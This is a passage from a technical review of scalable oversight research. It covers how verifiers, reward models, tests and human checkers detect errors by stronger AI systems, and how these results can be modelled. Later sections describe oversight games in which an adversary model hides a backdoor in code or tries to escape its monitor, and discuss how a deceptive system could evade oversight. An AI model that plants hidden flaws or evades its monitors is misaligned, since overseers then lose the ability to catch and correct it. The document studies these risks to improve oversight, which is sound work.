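The researchers' explanation is that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a problem about two bags of coloured balls, for example, GPT-4o calculated a probability of 1/5 and so rejected the correct answer, 1/3. The researchers had another model check GPT-4o's wrongful rejections for mistakes in solving the problem. The share of these rejections with such a mistake grew with difficulty and reached 39.1% on hard problems. The analysis covers only wrongful rejections, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o made similar mistakes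 but accepted the answer.

A flat TNR is a little surprising if γ is above zero. Strong generators make few mistakes on easy problems, even in 64 attempts, so most wrong answers to those problems come from weak generators, while wrong answers to hard problems come from all generators. Suppose φ = 1.5, γ = 0.5 and the other terms are zero. If all the wrong answers to easy problems come from generators with θ = 0, the verifier rejects 82% of them. If half the wrong answers to hard problems come from generators with θ = 4 and the rest from generators with θ = 0, it rejects only 60% of them, even though ε1 is zero. So if the TNR really is flat, a given generator's errors may be slightly easier to detect on harder problems.

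Unlike the other verifiers, two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict had a higher TNR, as well as a higher TPR, on easier problems. This suggests that ε1 is above zero for such verifiers, though a change in which generators make the errors could explain part of the rise in TNR. Most leading models now reason at length, so of the findings, an ε1 near zero is the least likely to hold for them.

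The trend in the TPR held for a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and with two other sets of instructions for the verifier. It also held when the researchers replaced the pass rate with a measure of difficulty that an overseer could compute even if nobody knew the answer. They had one small model answer each problem eight times and scored how varied the answers were, from 0 if all eight agreed to 1 if all differed.

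### Strong generators and accepted errors

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. The TNR fell substantially as generators got stronger, for nearly all verifiers and in all three subjects. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. That is a drop of 2.3 logits, so if the two generators were 4 logits apart in ability, γ would be about 0.6. Related models tend to accept each other's mistakes, which may exaggerate this drop, but verifiers from other families showed the same trend.

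Strong generators make fewer obvious errors. The researchers had a model search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in answers from stronger generators. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that two random primes always have an even sum. A verifier can catch this contradiction without knowing the answer. Strong generators were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake.

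Wrong answer keys could explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%, since strong generators are the most likely to give the correct answer when the key is wrong. For wrong keys to explain the whole drop, though, about four in five of the Qwen3-32B answers marked wrong would actually have to be correct, assuming the verifier rejects 5% of correct answers, and that isn't plausible.

The generator effect also appears when the verifier is a fixed set of tests instead of a model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger sets of tests as the truth. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from a weak model. Iyengar analysed the same data in October 2026 and found that wrong programs were more likely to pass if they came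 from a strong model. On one benchmark, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the rank correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models.

These results sound contradictory, but they concern different fractions. Strong models' errors pass more often, yet strong models make so few errors that most of their passing programs are right. The table uses Iyengar's two rates with invented accuracies, and assumes that the tests accept every right program:

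| Generator's accuracy | Wrong programs that pass | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 90% | 31% | 3% |

Stroebl and colleagues give examples of errors that pass ordinary tests. One function was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

Their work also shows how difficulty can affect precision even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. In a simple model based on Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, and the generator keeps trying until a program passes. A program that passes on the first attempt has a 16% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 42% if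 the first pass comes on the second attempt and 58% if it comes on the third, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard.

### Subtler errors or a more lenient verifier?

Iyengar found a different explanation for reward models, which give each answer a score. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B passed a fixed threshold more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B. But the larger model's right answers also scored higher. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for only nine of the 19 reward models, as expected by chance.

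The joint model misses this possibility because it includes the generator only in the equation for wrong answers. We can add a generator effect η to the equation for right answers:

logit TPR = λ_v + φ_v − r_i + ηθ_g

If η equals γ, stronger generators only make the verifier more lenient. With φ = 1.5, η and γ at 0.5, and the other terms at zero, a verifier accepts 82% of right answers and rejects 82% of wrong ones when θ = 0. When θ = 4, it accepts 97% of right answers but rejects only 38% of wrong ones. Lowering the verifier's leniency, λ, by 2 restores both rates to 82%. If η were zero, no change in leniency could restore both.

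Zhou and colleagues describe the rise in TPR with generator strength as slight, but they are measuring it in percentages. A rise from 90% to 98% would be 1.7 logits, about three-quarters of the size of the 2.3-logit drop in their mathematics example. Some of the drop that seems to come from subtler errors could therefore come from leniency towards well-written answers. Iyengar's result compares only two generators, though, and choosing the thresholds required answers from each generator that were known to be right. A set of pass-or-fail tests also has no threshold to adjust.

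Checking helps less when the verifier accepts more errors. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that checks by GPT-4o helped weak and mid-strength generators most. Without checking, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. Among the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap was only 2.5 points.

### When a better solver isn't a better verifier

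Averaged over all problems, a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with its own solving accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found three different patterns when they separated the problems by pass rate:

- On hard problems (0.1–0.3), better solvers were hardly better verifiers. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 after some early gains, and in the other subjects it was flat.
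- On medium problems (0.4–0.5), balanced accuracy rose in a straight line with solving accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On easy problems (0.8–0.9), the rise was steady until solving accuracy reached about 90%. Beyond that, small gains in solving went with large gains in checking.

The joint model can explain the pattern on easy problems, because when solving accuracy is near 100%, a large difference in ability changes it very little. Suppose φ = 1 + 0.5θ, the item has b = −2, and the other terms are zero. As θ rises from −2 to 0, solving accuracy rises from 50% to 88% and balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.73. As θ rises from 0 to 2, solving accuracy rises only 10 more points, but balanced accuracy rises by another 0.15.

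The hard problems are where an additive model fails. If φ rises with θ, a better solver should be a better verifier on every item, by the same number of logits. It isn't enough to assume instead that a verifier judges correctly when it can solve the problem and guesses otherwise. That would give a balanced accuracy of (1 + p)/2, where p is the verifier's solving accuracy. The table compares this rule with approximate results that Zhou and colleagues report for mathematics:

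| Problems | Verifier's solving accuracy | Balanced accuracy | (1 + p)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.2–0.3) | 0.4 (Qwen2.5-72B) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hard (0.2–0.3) | 0.6 (Qwen3-32B) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Medium (0.4–0.5) | 0.5 (another model) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Medium (0.4–0.5) | 0.8 (Qwen3-32B) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The researchers suggest that extra ability didn't help on the hard problems because even the best verifiers weren't good enough at them. This explanation seems incomplete, since Qwen3-32B could solve 60% of those problems. Models may also be worse at solving problems while judging, as Sun and colleagues proposed.

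One repair is to give each item a discrimination, a, in the verdict equations, as the 2PL does for answers:

logit TPR = λ_v + aφ_v − r_i

logit TNR = −λ_v + aφ_v − e_i − γθ_g

If an item's discrimination, a, falls towards zero as its difficulty, b, rises, differences in verifier ability stop mattering on hard items. Making a depend on b in a simple way would add only one or two parameters, but nobody appears to have fitted such a model.

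Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems (0.9–1.0), yet their balanced accuracies on these problems differed by about 0.1. This gap fits a model with a separate φ, but it could also fit one with a single ability, because problems this easy can't show how far apart the two models' θ values are.

Stronger verifiers are therefore not always worth their cost. Zhou and colleagues compared the gains from using GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. The difference shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the generator was strong. But in those cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

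### Verdicts worse than chance

On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, the verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 0.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that accept an answer only if it matches their own. Since such a verifier has a TPR of p and an FPR of (1 − p)c, where c is the chance that two wrong answers agree, its balanced accuracy is below 0.5 whenever

p < c/(1 + c)

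If the item has k options and wrong answers are spread evenly, c is 1/(k − 1) and the condition becomes p < 1/k. In other words, the verifier judges worse than chance exactly when it answers worse than chance. Some of these problems had only three possible answers, so a pass rate below 0.3 already meant that the models were doing worse than random guessing. A verifier that never finds the right answer would get these results:

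| Options | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0% | 89% | 0.44 |

Zhou and colleagues note that the effect is weaker when there are many possible answers, and they didn't see it in mathematics or on MMLU-Pro. But having many possible answers helps only if models make different mistakes. If p = 0.1 and c = 0.9 because models that err nearly always give the same wrong answer, the verifier accepts 10% of right answers and 81% of wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.15.

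The joint model can produce rates below one half by making r and e large. But it would still predict that more able verifiers do better, whereas the researchers found almost no relationship between solving accuracy and balanced accuracy on these problems. If verifiers work by comparing answers, a model of them needs p and c for each item, and c is a property of a pair of systems.

### Stronger models share more mistakes

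Goel and colleagues measured how alike models' mistakes are, using the answers of 130 models to two collections of hard multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 60% of ten-option questions would be expected to agree on about 38% of them. If they actually agreed on 60%, their similarity would be about 0.36. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also counts near-agreement.

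The researchers divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both collections. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Wrong answer keys may explain a little of the trend, since two strong models that both give the true answer will appear to share a mistake.

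Two models failing on the same problems is weaker evidence that they share blind spots. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems correlate at 0.80, and that both models solve 38 of 128 problems less than 5% of the time. A Rasch model would predict a similar pattern even if the models' mistakes had nothing in common, because some problems are hard for every model. The overlap still matters in practice, because combining the two models' attempts raised success by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been unrelated.

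Judges' errors also overlap. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, nine leading AI judges together carry about as much information as two independent votes. A correlation of about 0.44 between every pair of judges would produce this result.

### What newer models show

GPT-4o and the open models that Zhou and colleagues tested are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. No published study appears to have repeated their full design on current models. Several 2026 studies cover parts of the design, but they don't compare strong and weak generators on the same problems, so they can't be used to update the estimate of γ.

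Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark 888 AI-written proofs of university-level mathematics problems, then asked newer models to judge them. They also tested how well the same models wrote proofs. The table gives results for six of the models, with φ and λ calculated from the published TPR and TNR by setting the average r and e of these proofs to zero:

| Model | Score for writing undergraduate-level proofs | TPR | TNR | Ability φ | Leniency λ |
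|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5 | 79% | 73% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96% | 38% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78% | 71% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 67% | 65% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94% | 49% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 95% | 39% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Solving scores poorly predict φ here. Across all 11 model settings in the study, the correlation is about −0.24. With so few settings, this can't be distinguished from zero, but it doesn't suggest a strong positive link. The result resembles the flat pattern that Zhou and colleagues found on hard problems. Weaker solvers tended to be more lenient (correlation −0.57), though Opus 4.8 was an exception. Kong and colleagues kept only proofs that were hard for a smaller verifier to judge, which may have narrowed the differences in φ.

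Which verifier ranks higher also depends on the measure. GPT-5.5 has a higher balanced accuracy than Opus 4.8 (76% against 67%) but a slightly lower φ. If the joint model is right, Opus 4.8 without its leniency would judge about 80% of valid proofs and about 80% of invalid proofs correctly. GPT-5.5's TNR falls from 73% to 55% when it must also explain the error properly.

Instructions can greatly change how lenient a verifier is. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models on olympiad-level proofs. Strict step-by-step instructions made all the models reject more correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%. Any estimate of φ and λ therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions.

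Averaged across instructions, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading ones, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points on average. When the smaller models accepted a flawed proof, they sometimes repeated its faulty step and sometimes supplied a missing argument themselves. Combining 12 checks with varied instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, so part of the smaller models' disadvantage came from how they checked proofs rather than from a lack of ability.

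Verifiers can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, write programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid work (79–96%) than at accepting valid work (21–70%). On average, the programs accepted 40% of valid work on coding tasks and 79% on tasks that involved calling software tools. How hard it is to recognise a right answer evidently depends on the kind of task and the form of the check, as well as on how hard the task is to solve.

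Similarly strong solvers can also differ widely in how often they detect a flaw in the question. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 engineering problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of 30 problems that contained a contradiction, while Opus 4.8 rejected 7. The models were trying to solve these problems rather than judge someone else's answer. Such counts can also change between rounds of testing, as when Opus 5 rejected 23 of the 30 in the first round and 12 in the second.

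## What have fitted ratings predicted about weaker systems overseeing stronger ones?

In most of the experiments so far, the generator was trying to give a right answer, but an overseer may also face a system that is trying to evade oversight. Engels and colleagues fitted ratings to contests of this kind, one for overseeing and another for evading oversight. This is the closest published case to a model with separate generator and verifier abilities. They then used the ratings to estimate how often a weak overseer would succeed against a much stronger system.

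### Two ratings for each model

Fourteen language models played four games, each model as both overseer and adversary. The results of each game form a 14-by-14 table of win rates, with a row for each overseer and a column for each adversary. Each model gets two Elo ratings fitted to this table, E_G as an overseer and E_H as an adversary, which reduces 196 win rates to 28 ratings. The usual Elo formula converts the gap E_G − E_H into the overseer's chance of winning. Since Elo is the Rasch model in different units, this treats overseers as test-takers and adversaries as items.

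A model's two ratings can be compared here, because adding the same number to every rating is the only change that leaves the predictions the same. In the joint model, θ and φ have unrelated zero points, so they can't be compared this way. If a model's overseer rating is the higher of its two, it should win more than half the time when it oversees a copy of itself. Which rating is higher depends on the rules as well as the model, because a rule that favours overseers raises every overseer rating.

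Engels and colleagues then related both ratings to general ability, which they measured with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. They assumed that a model's rating in a game stays at a floor until the model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, then levels off at a ceiling when better play is no longer possible. For each set of ratings, they compared four versions of this curve (a plain line, a line with a floor, a line with a ceiling, and a line with both), using a criterion that favours close fit and penalises extra parameters.

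They first tried the idea on a counting game. Two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play, and all three phases appeared. The weakest models often broke the rules, stronger ones played better as their ability rose, and the strongest played perfectly and had higher ratings when they went first.

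### How the ratings rise with general ability

The four oversight games differ in which role gains more from general ability:

| Game | What happens | How the ratings change with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion and votes | Both rise, overseers faster |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers | Judges improve, debaters stay about level |
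| Backdoor Code | One model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it | Both rise, adversaries faster but from a lower start |
| Wargames | In a simulated story, an AI system tries to escape its monitor | Both rise, overseers faster |

On the sloping part of the curves, with m_G and m_H for the two slopes, the overseer's advantage is

E_G − E_H = constant + m_G × (overseer's general ability) − m_H × (adversary's general ability)

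The slope m_H corresponds to γ, the effect of generator strength on detection, and m_G corresponds to α1, the link between a system's general ability and its skill at checking. If both systems gain 100 points of general ability, the overseer's advantage changes by 100 × (m_G − m_H). If only the adversary gains 100 points, the advantage falls by 100 × m_H, whatever the value of m_G. The favourable slopes in three of the games therefore do not help an overseer whose ability stays the same, such as a person.

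The line for debaters could be level even if stronger models are more persuasive, because one debater argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, so gains in persuasiveness on the two sides can cancel. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the difficulty of the debated questions stayed the same, so the line for judges may rise because stronger judges knew more of the answers. In that case the slope would measure answering ability and tell us little about questions that are too hard for the judge.

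In Backdoor Code, the adversary's rating rises with model ability because the rating includes the skill of producing working code. Abler models more often produced a flawed program that met the game's requirements, but once a program met them, the overseer was no less likely to catch the flaw if an abler model had written it. In the joint model's terms, γ is near zero in this game. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger generators' errors are much harder to detect, but those errors were accidental. Planting a subtle flaw on purpose is perhaps a separate skill that the Backdoor Code models had not developed.

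### Overseeing a strong system in several steps

One proposal for controlling very capable AI is to work upwards in stages. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. With n steps, every step must succeed, so

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

More steps mean a smaller gap in ability at each one, but also more chances to fail. The simplest case has both slopes equal to 1. Let Δ be the total gap in general ability, and let A be the overseer's rating advantage over an adversary of the same general ability. The paper's formula can then be rearranged as

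P(success) = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

It gives these results:

| Gap Δ | Advantage A | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% | 40% |
| 1,200 | 800 | 9% | 58% | 80% | 83% |

In the first row, the overseer has no advantage over an equally able adversary. Each step, however small, has less than a one-half chance of success, so adding steps only makes failure more likely. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case, and their numerical results suggest the same when the adversary has the advantage. In the last row, a single step would almost certainly fail, but working in stages would probably succeed. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln 10/400, or one step per logit of general ability.

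When the slopes are unequal, the overseer's odds change from one step of the chain to the next. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from general ability than adversaries do, so later steps are easier for them and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range the adversaries have overtaken the overseers, and one step is best again.

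Engels and colleagues then applied the fitted lines to a target 400 points above the starting overseer, choosing the best number of steps for each game. The estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. In their summary, they add that success falls towards zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off near 50%.

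The 51.7% success rate for Debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. If a judge knows the right side in a share f of debates and guesses in the rest, it is right in f + (1 − f)/2 of them, so f here is only about 3%. The Elo formula, like the Rasch model, sets no minimum success rate to account for guessing.

The risk of failure also accumulates if the whole process has to be repeated. If each round has a 1% chance of failing and one failure is permanent, there is about a 50% chance of losing control within 69 rounds.

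### What the ratings leave out

The 400-point estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had an Arena rating of 1,103, and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1,377. They are 274 points apart, so any 400-point gap must involve at least one system outside the tested range. The estimates also assume that the lines continue without reaching a ceiling. The experiments ran between February and April 2025, on models far weaker than today's leading ones.

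The model includes two abilities but no item difficulty, so a change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in skill. Suppose an overseer wins 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. It wins 60% overall when half the cases are hard, but 42% when four in five are. This shift lowers its rating relative to the adversary by about 125 points, although neither system has changed.

Pooling easy and hard cases can also make slopes look too shallow. Suppose the overseer's logit of winning is 2 on half the cases and −2 on the other half, so that it wins 50% overall. If its ability rises by 1 logit, it wins 61% overall, and the pooled logit rises by only 0.45.

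Both problems could be reduced in Debate and Backdoor Code, which reuse the same questions and programming problems across models. One could add a difficulty d for each item:

logit P(overseer wins) = overseer's skill − adversary's skill − dᵢ

This would show whether a judge still has an advantage on questions it can't answer, but only if the data include enough of them. The debates used just 20 questions from each of four datasets.

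Arena ratings are also a weak measure of general ability, because they record which chatbot's replies people prefer, and a model can rise by writing in a style that people like. Engels and colleagues suggest that this explains some outliers in the counting game. Random error in the ratings makes both fitted slopes too shallow. If a fifth of the variation in Arena ratings were unrelated to general ability, the slopes would be about 20% too low. Both would shrink by the same proportion, so the comparison between overseers and adversaries would still hold, but the forecasts for a 400-point gap would change. A preference for confident or charming replies could distort the results more than random error, because the same style may also help a model win at Mafia.

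Multiplying the win probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. They warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound errors or reduce them. One likely source of dependence is that each overseer in a chain would be closely related to the system it oversees, and related models tend to accept each other's mistakes. If this lowered the overseer's effective rating by 200 points at each of the seven steps in the last row of the table above, the chance of success would drop from 83% to 57%. The ratings don't include this effect, because each is an average over opponents from many families.

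The adversaries were also following instructions to deceive. A model trained to evade oversight might do better than its rating suggests, but the researchers couldn't retrain many of the models because their owners don't release them.

### People who know that the system is usually right

A person overseeing an AI system often knows its answer before starting to check it, and expects it to be right. Earlier experiments on debate mostly avoided this situation. They compared debate with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting the adviser was no better than guessing. Recchia and colleagues instead told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and arranged for it to be right on exactly 75% of the questions.

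In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer alone, talked to a chatbot, and then gave a final answer. Half first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments showed no significant benefit in the planned tests. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read them did better on the questions the model got wrong.

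The study recorded people's confidence as probabilities, so we can roughly separate trust from discernment. The log-odds that participants gave to the model's answer rose by 1.51 when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. The average of these increases, about 1.16, reflects trust, a general move towards the model's answer that resembles leniency. Half the difference between them, about 0.36, reflects discernment, the part that depends on whether the answer was right, which resembles verifier ability. Trust therefore accounted for about three times as much of the movement as discernment did.

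Reading both arguments reduced people's average move towards the model from 1.60 to 1.07, but did not detectably change how much that move depended on whether the model was correct. It seems to have made people less lenient without making them clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That would explain why it helped when the model was wrong but gave no clear benefit overall.

Simply accepting a good model's answers is hard to beat. On two-choice questions, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. If the model is right with probability π, checking beats accepting everything only when

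(1 − π) × TNR > π × (1 − TPR)

If the model is right 75% of the time (π = 0.75) and the checker has a TPR of 90%, the checker must catch more than 30% of the errors to improve on the model. If the model is right more than 91% of the time, a checker with this TPR can't improve on it even by catching every error.

In the second study, people had more time and better tools. The 106 participants, all freelancers, each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and reported their confidence at each stage. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to research. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, not a significant difference. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help, so better suggestions might have improved accuracy.

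After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when participants received a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias. Someone who finds support for one of the model's claims may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the error is elsewhere.

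Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the two main groups. Luck alone would produce about 6 points on 48 questions of equal difficulty. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group is very small, but the pattern suggests that a shared source of advice can hide differences in ability. If everyone mostly agrees with the model, their scores mainly reflect the model's accuracy.

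In a statistical model, the log-odds that participants gave to the right answer varied much more between questions (standard deviation 0.85) than between people (0.29). Some of the variation between questions must come from whether GPT-4 answered them correctly, since its answer influenced everyone who saw it.

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with an AI assistant outscored both the assistant and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues also offer a less hopeful reading of this result, that many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. On the academic questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. If a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the assistant is right on 60% of the others, together they score 72%, even if the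 person never judges an argument. If the assistant's accuracy on the others rises to 95%, the pair scores 96.5%, and the person's knowledge adds almost nothing.

These forms of help were simple, and the models were early. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had done better than simply consulting a leading model that chose which answer to defend.

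### Trust that changes from one task to the next

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people overseeing an agent that writes code, whereas the model's answers in the earlier studies were fixed texts or conversations. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

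Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 cases they examined a risk related to the task's requirements. In 35 of these they produced evidence that could reveal the fault, in 30 they recognised it, and in 26 they fixed it. They fixed the other two faults in other ways.

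The most common problem was checking the wrong thing. One program for tracking charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Converting the success rates to logits shows how much the results depended on the task, the person and the situation:

| Comparison | Lower rate | Higher rate | Difference in logits |
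|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest and easiest task | 8% | 75% | 3.5 |
| After an intervening correct task, and directly after a visible failure | 9% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Beginner and advanced programmers | 17% | 57% | 1.9 |
| First and second round | 28% | 51% | 1.0 |

The second row is the least certain. It compares 1 fault fixed out of 11 with 12 out of 24, and the smaller group had only six people. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. There were also only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and picking out the hardest and easiest of six tasks exaggerates the difference between them. Even so, one person's chance of catching a fault seems to vary with recent events about as much as it differs between a beginner and an expert.

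Participants improved in the second round, after seeing how their first three programs had performed. They checked about as often as before, but their checks more often led them to recognise the fault. Either practice or reduced trust could explain this. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, though, several described checking less after repeated successes, including one who said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

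A single ability number can't describe an overseer like this. The simplest addition is a term for trust. Let T be the person's belief, in log-odds, that the system is right before they examine an answer, and let τ be how much weight they give it:

logit P(accept) = λ + τT + φ for a right answer

logit P(accept) = λ + τT − φ for a wrong answer

Suppose φ = 1.5, λ = 0 and τ = 1. A person who believes the system is right 75% of the time catches 60% of its errors. If they believe it is right 95% of the time, they catch 19%, although their ability and the errors are the same. An analyst who saw only the lower rate might conclude that the stronger system made subtler errors, and so overestimate γ.

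Even this version may be too simple, because trust also affects how hard people look. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the fault, but looking for longer probably helped too. In the study of online research, trust seems to have influenced how people interpreted what they found. In both cases φ would depend on T.

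An experiment could test whether trust in a system changes only how leniently people judge its answers. Comparable groups would judge the same right and wrong answers after receiving different information about how reliable the system had been. If trust changes only leniency, the TPR and TNR will move in opposite directions and the log diagnostic odds ratio will stay at 2φ. If the ratio falls as trust rises, trust is also making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

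## What do the parameters imply for oversight of harder tasks?

The joint model's equations show when a verifier's acceptance stops being evidence that an answer is right. The conditions below follow from those equations, but nobody has tested them on a fitted joint model. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

### When acceptance stops being evidence

Acceptance is evidence of correctness only if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, which means that the log diagnostic odds ratio must be positive. In the joint model this ratio, D for short, is 2φ − r − e − γθ, so the condition is

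2φ > r + e + γθ

The verifier's leniency λ cancels out of the condition, so making the verifier stricter can't help once the condition fails. It would still be at least as likely to reject a right answer as a wrong one.

While the condition holds, leniency still affects precision. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR, which is close to 1 for a very lenient verifier and approaches e^D for a very strict one. If D = 1 and the generator is right half the time, precision is 62% at λ = 0. Extreme strictness could raise it to 73%, but the verifier would then accept almost nothing.

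*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets a more practical goal for OSVerify, a verifier of mathematical solutions. OSVerify should reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small, fixed share of correct ones. If that share is 5%, a verifier with D = 3 rejects 51% of wrong solutions and one with D = 1 rejects 13%. With D = 0 it rejects 5%, the same as rejecting at random.

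Developers tend to give stronger systems harder tasks. Suppose that generators are always as able as the tasks are hard (θ = b), so that they are right half the time. Using the lines r = ρ0 + ρ1·b and e = ε0 + ε1·b, acceptance is informative up to a difficulty of

b* = (2φ − ρ0 − ε0) / (ρ1 + ε1 + γ)

In the running example, φ is 1.5, ρ1 and γ are both 0.5, and the other constants are zero, so b* is 3. Precision is 82% when b and θ are both 0, and falls to 73% when both are 1, 62% when both are 2, and 50% when both are 3. If they rise together past 3, the equations predict verdicts worse than chance, because they have no floor for guessing.

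The result depends heavily on the slopes: b* is 4 if they add up to 0.75 instead of 1, and 2.4 if they add up to 1.25. The six recent models in the AdvancedMathBench table had φ between 0.7 and 1.4, measured against the average proof in that set. If their slopes add up to 1, their acceptance would become worthless on problems 1.4 to 2.8 logits harder, answered by generators that are more able by the same amount. Nobody has estimated the slopes for these verifiers.

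Verifiers may improve too. Let φ rise by ω for each unit of generator ability. With θ = b, each further unit changes D by 2ω − (ρ1 + ε1 + γ), so checking keeps pace when

2ω ≥ ρ1 + ε1 + γ

| ω | D at θ = b = 0 | D at θ = b = 4 | b* |
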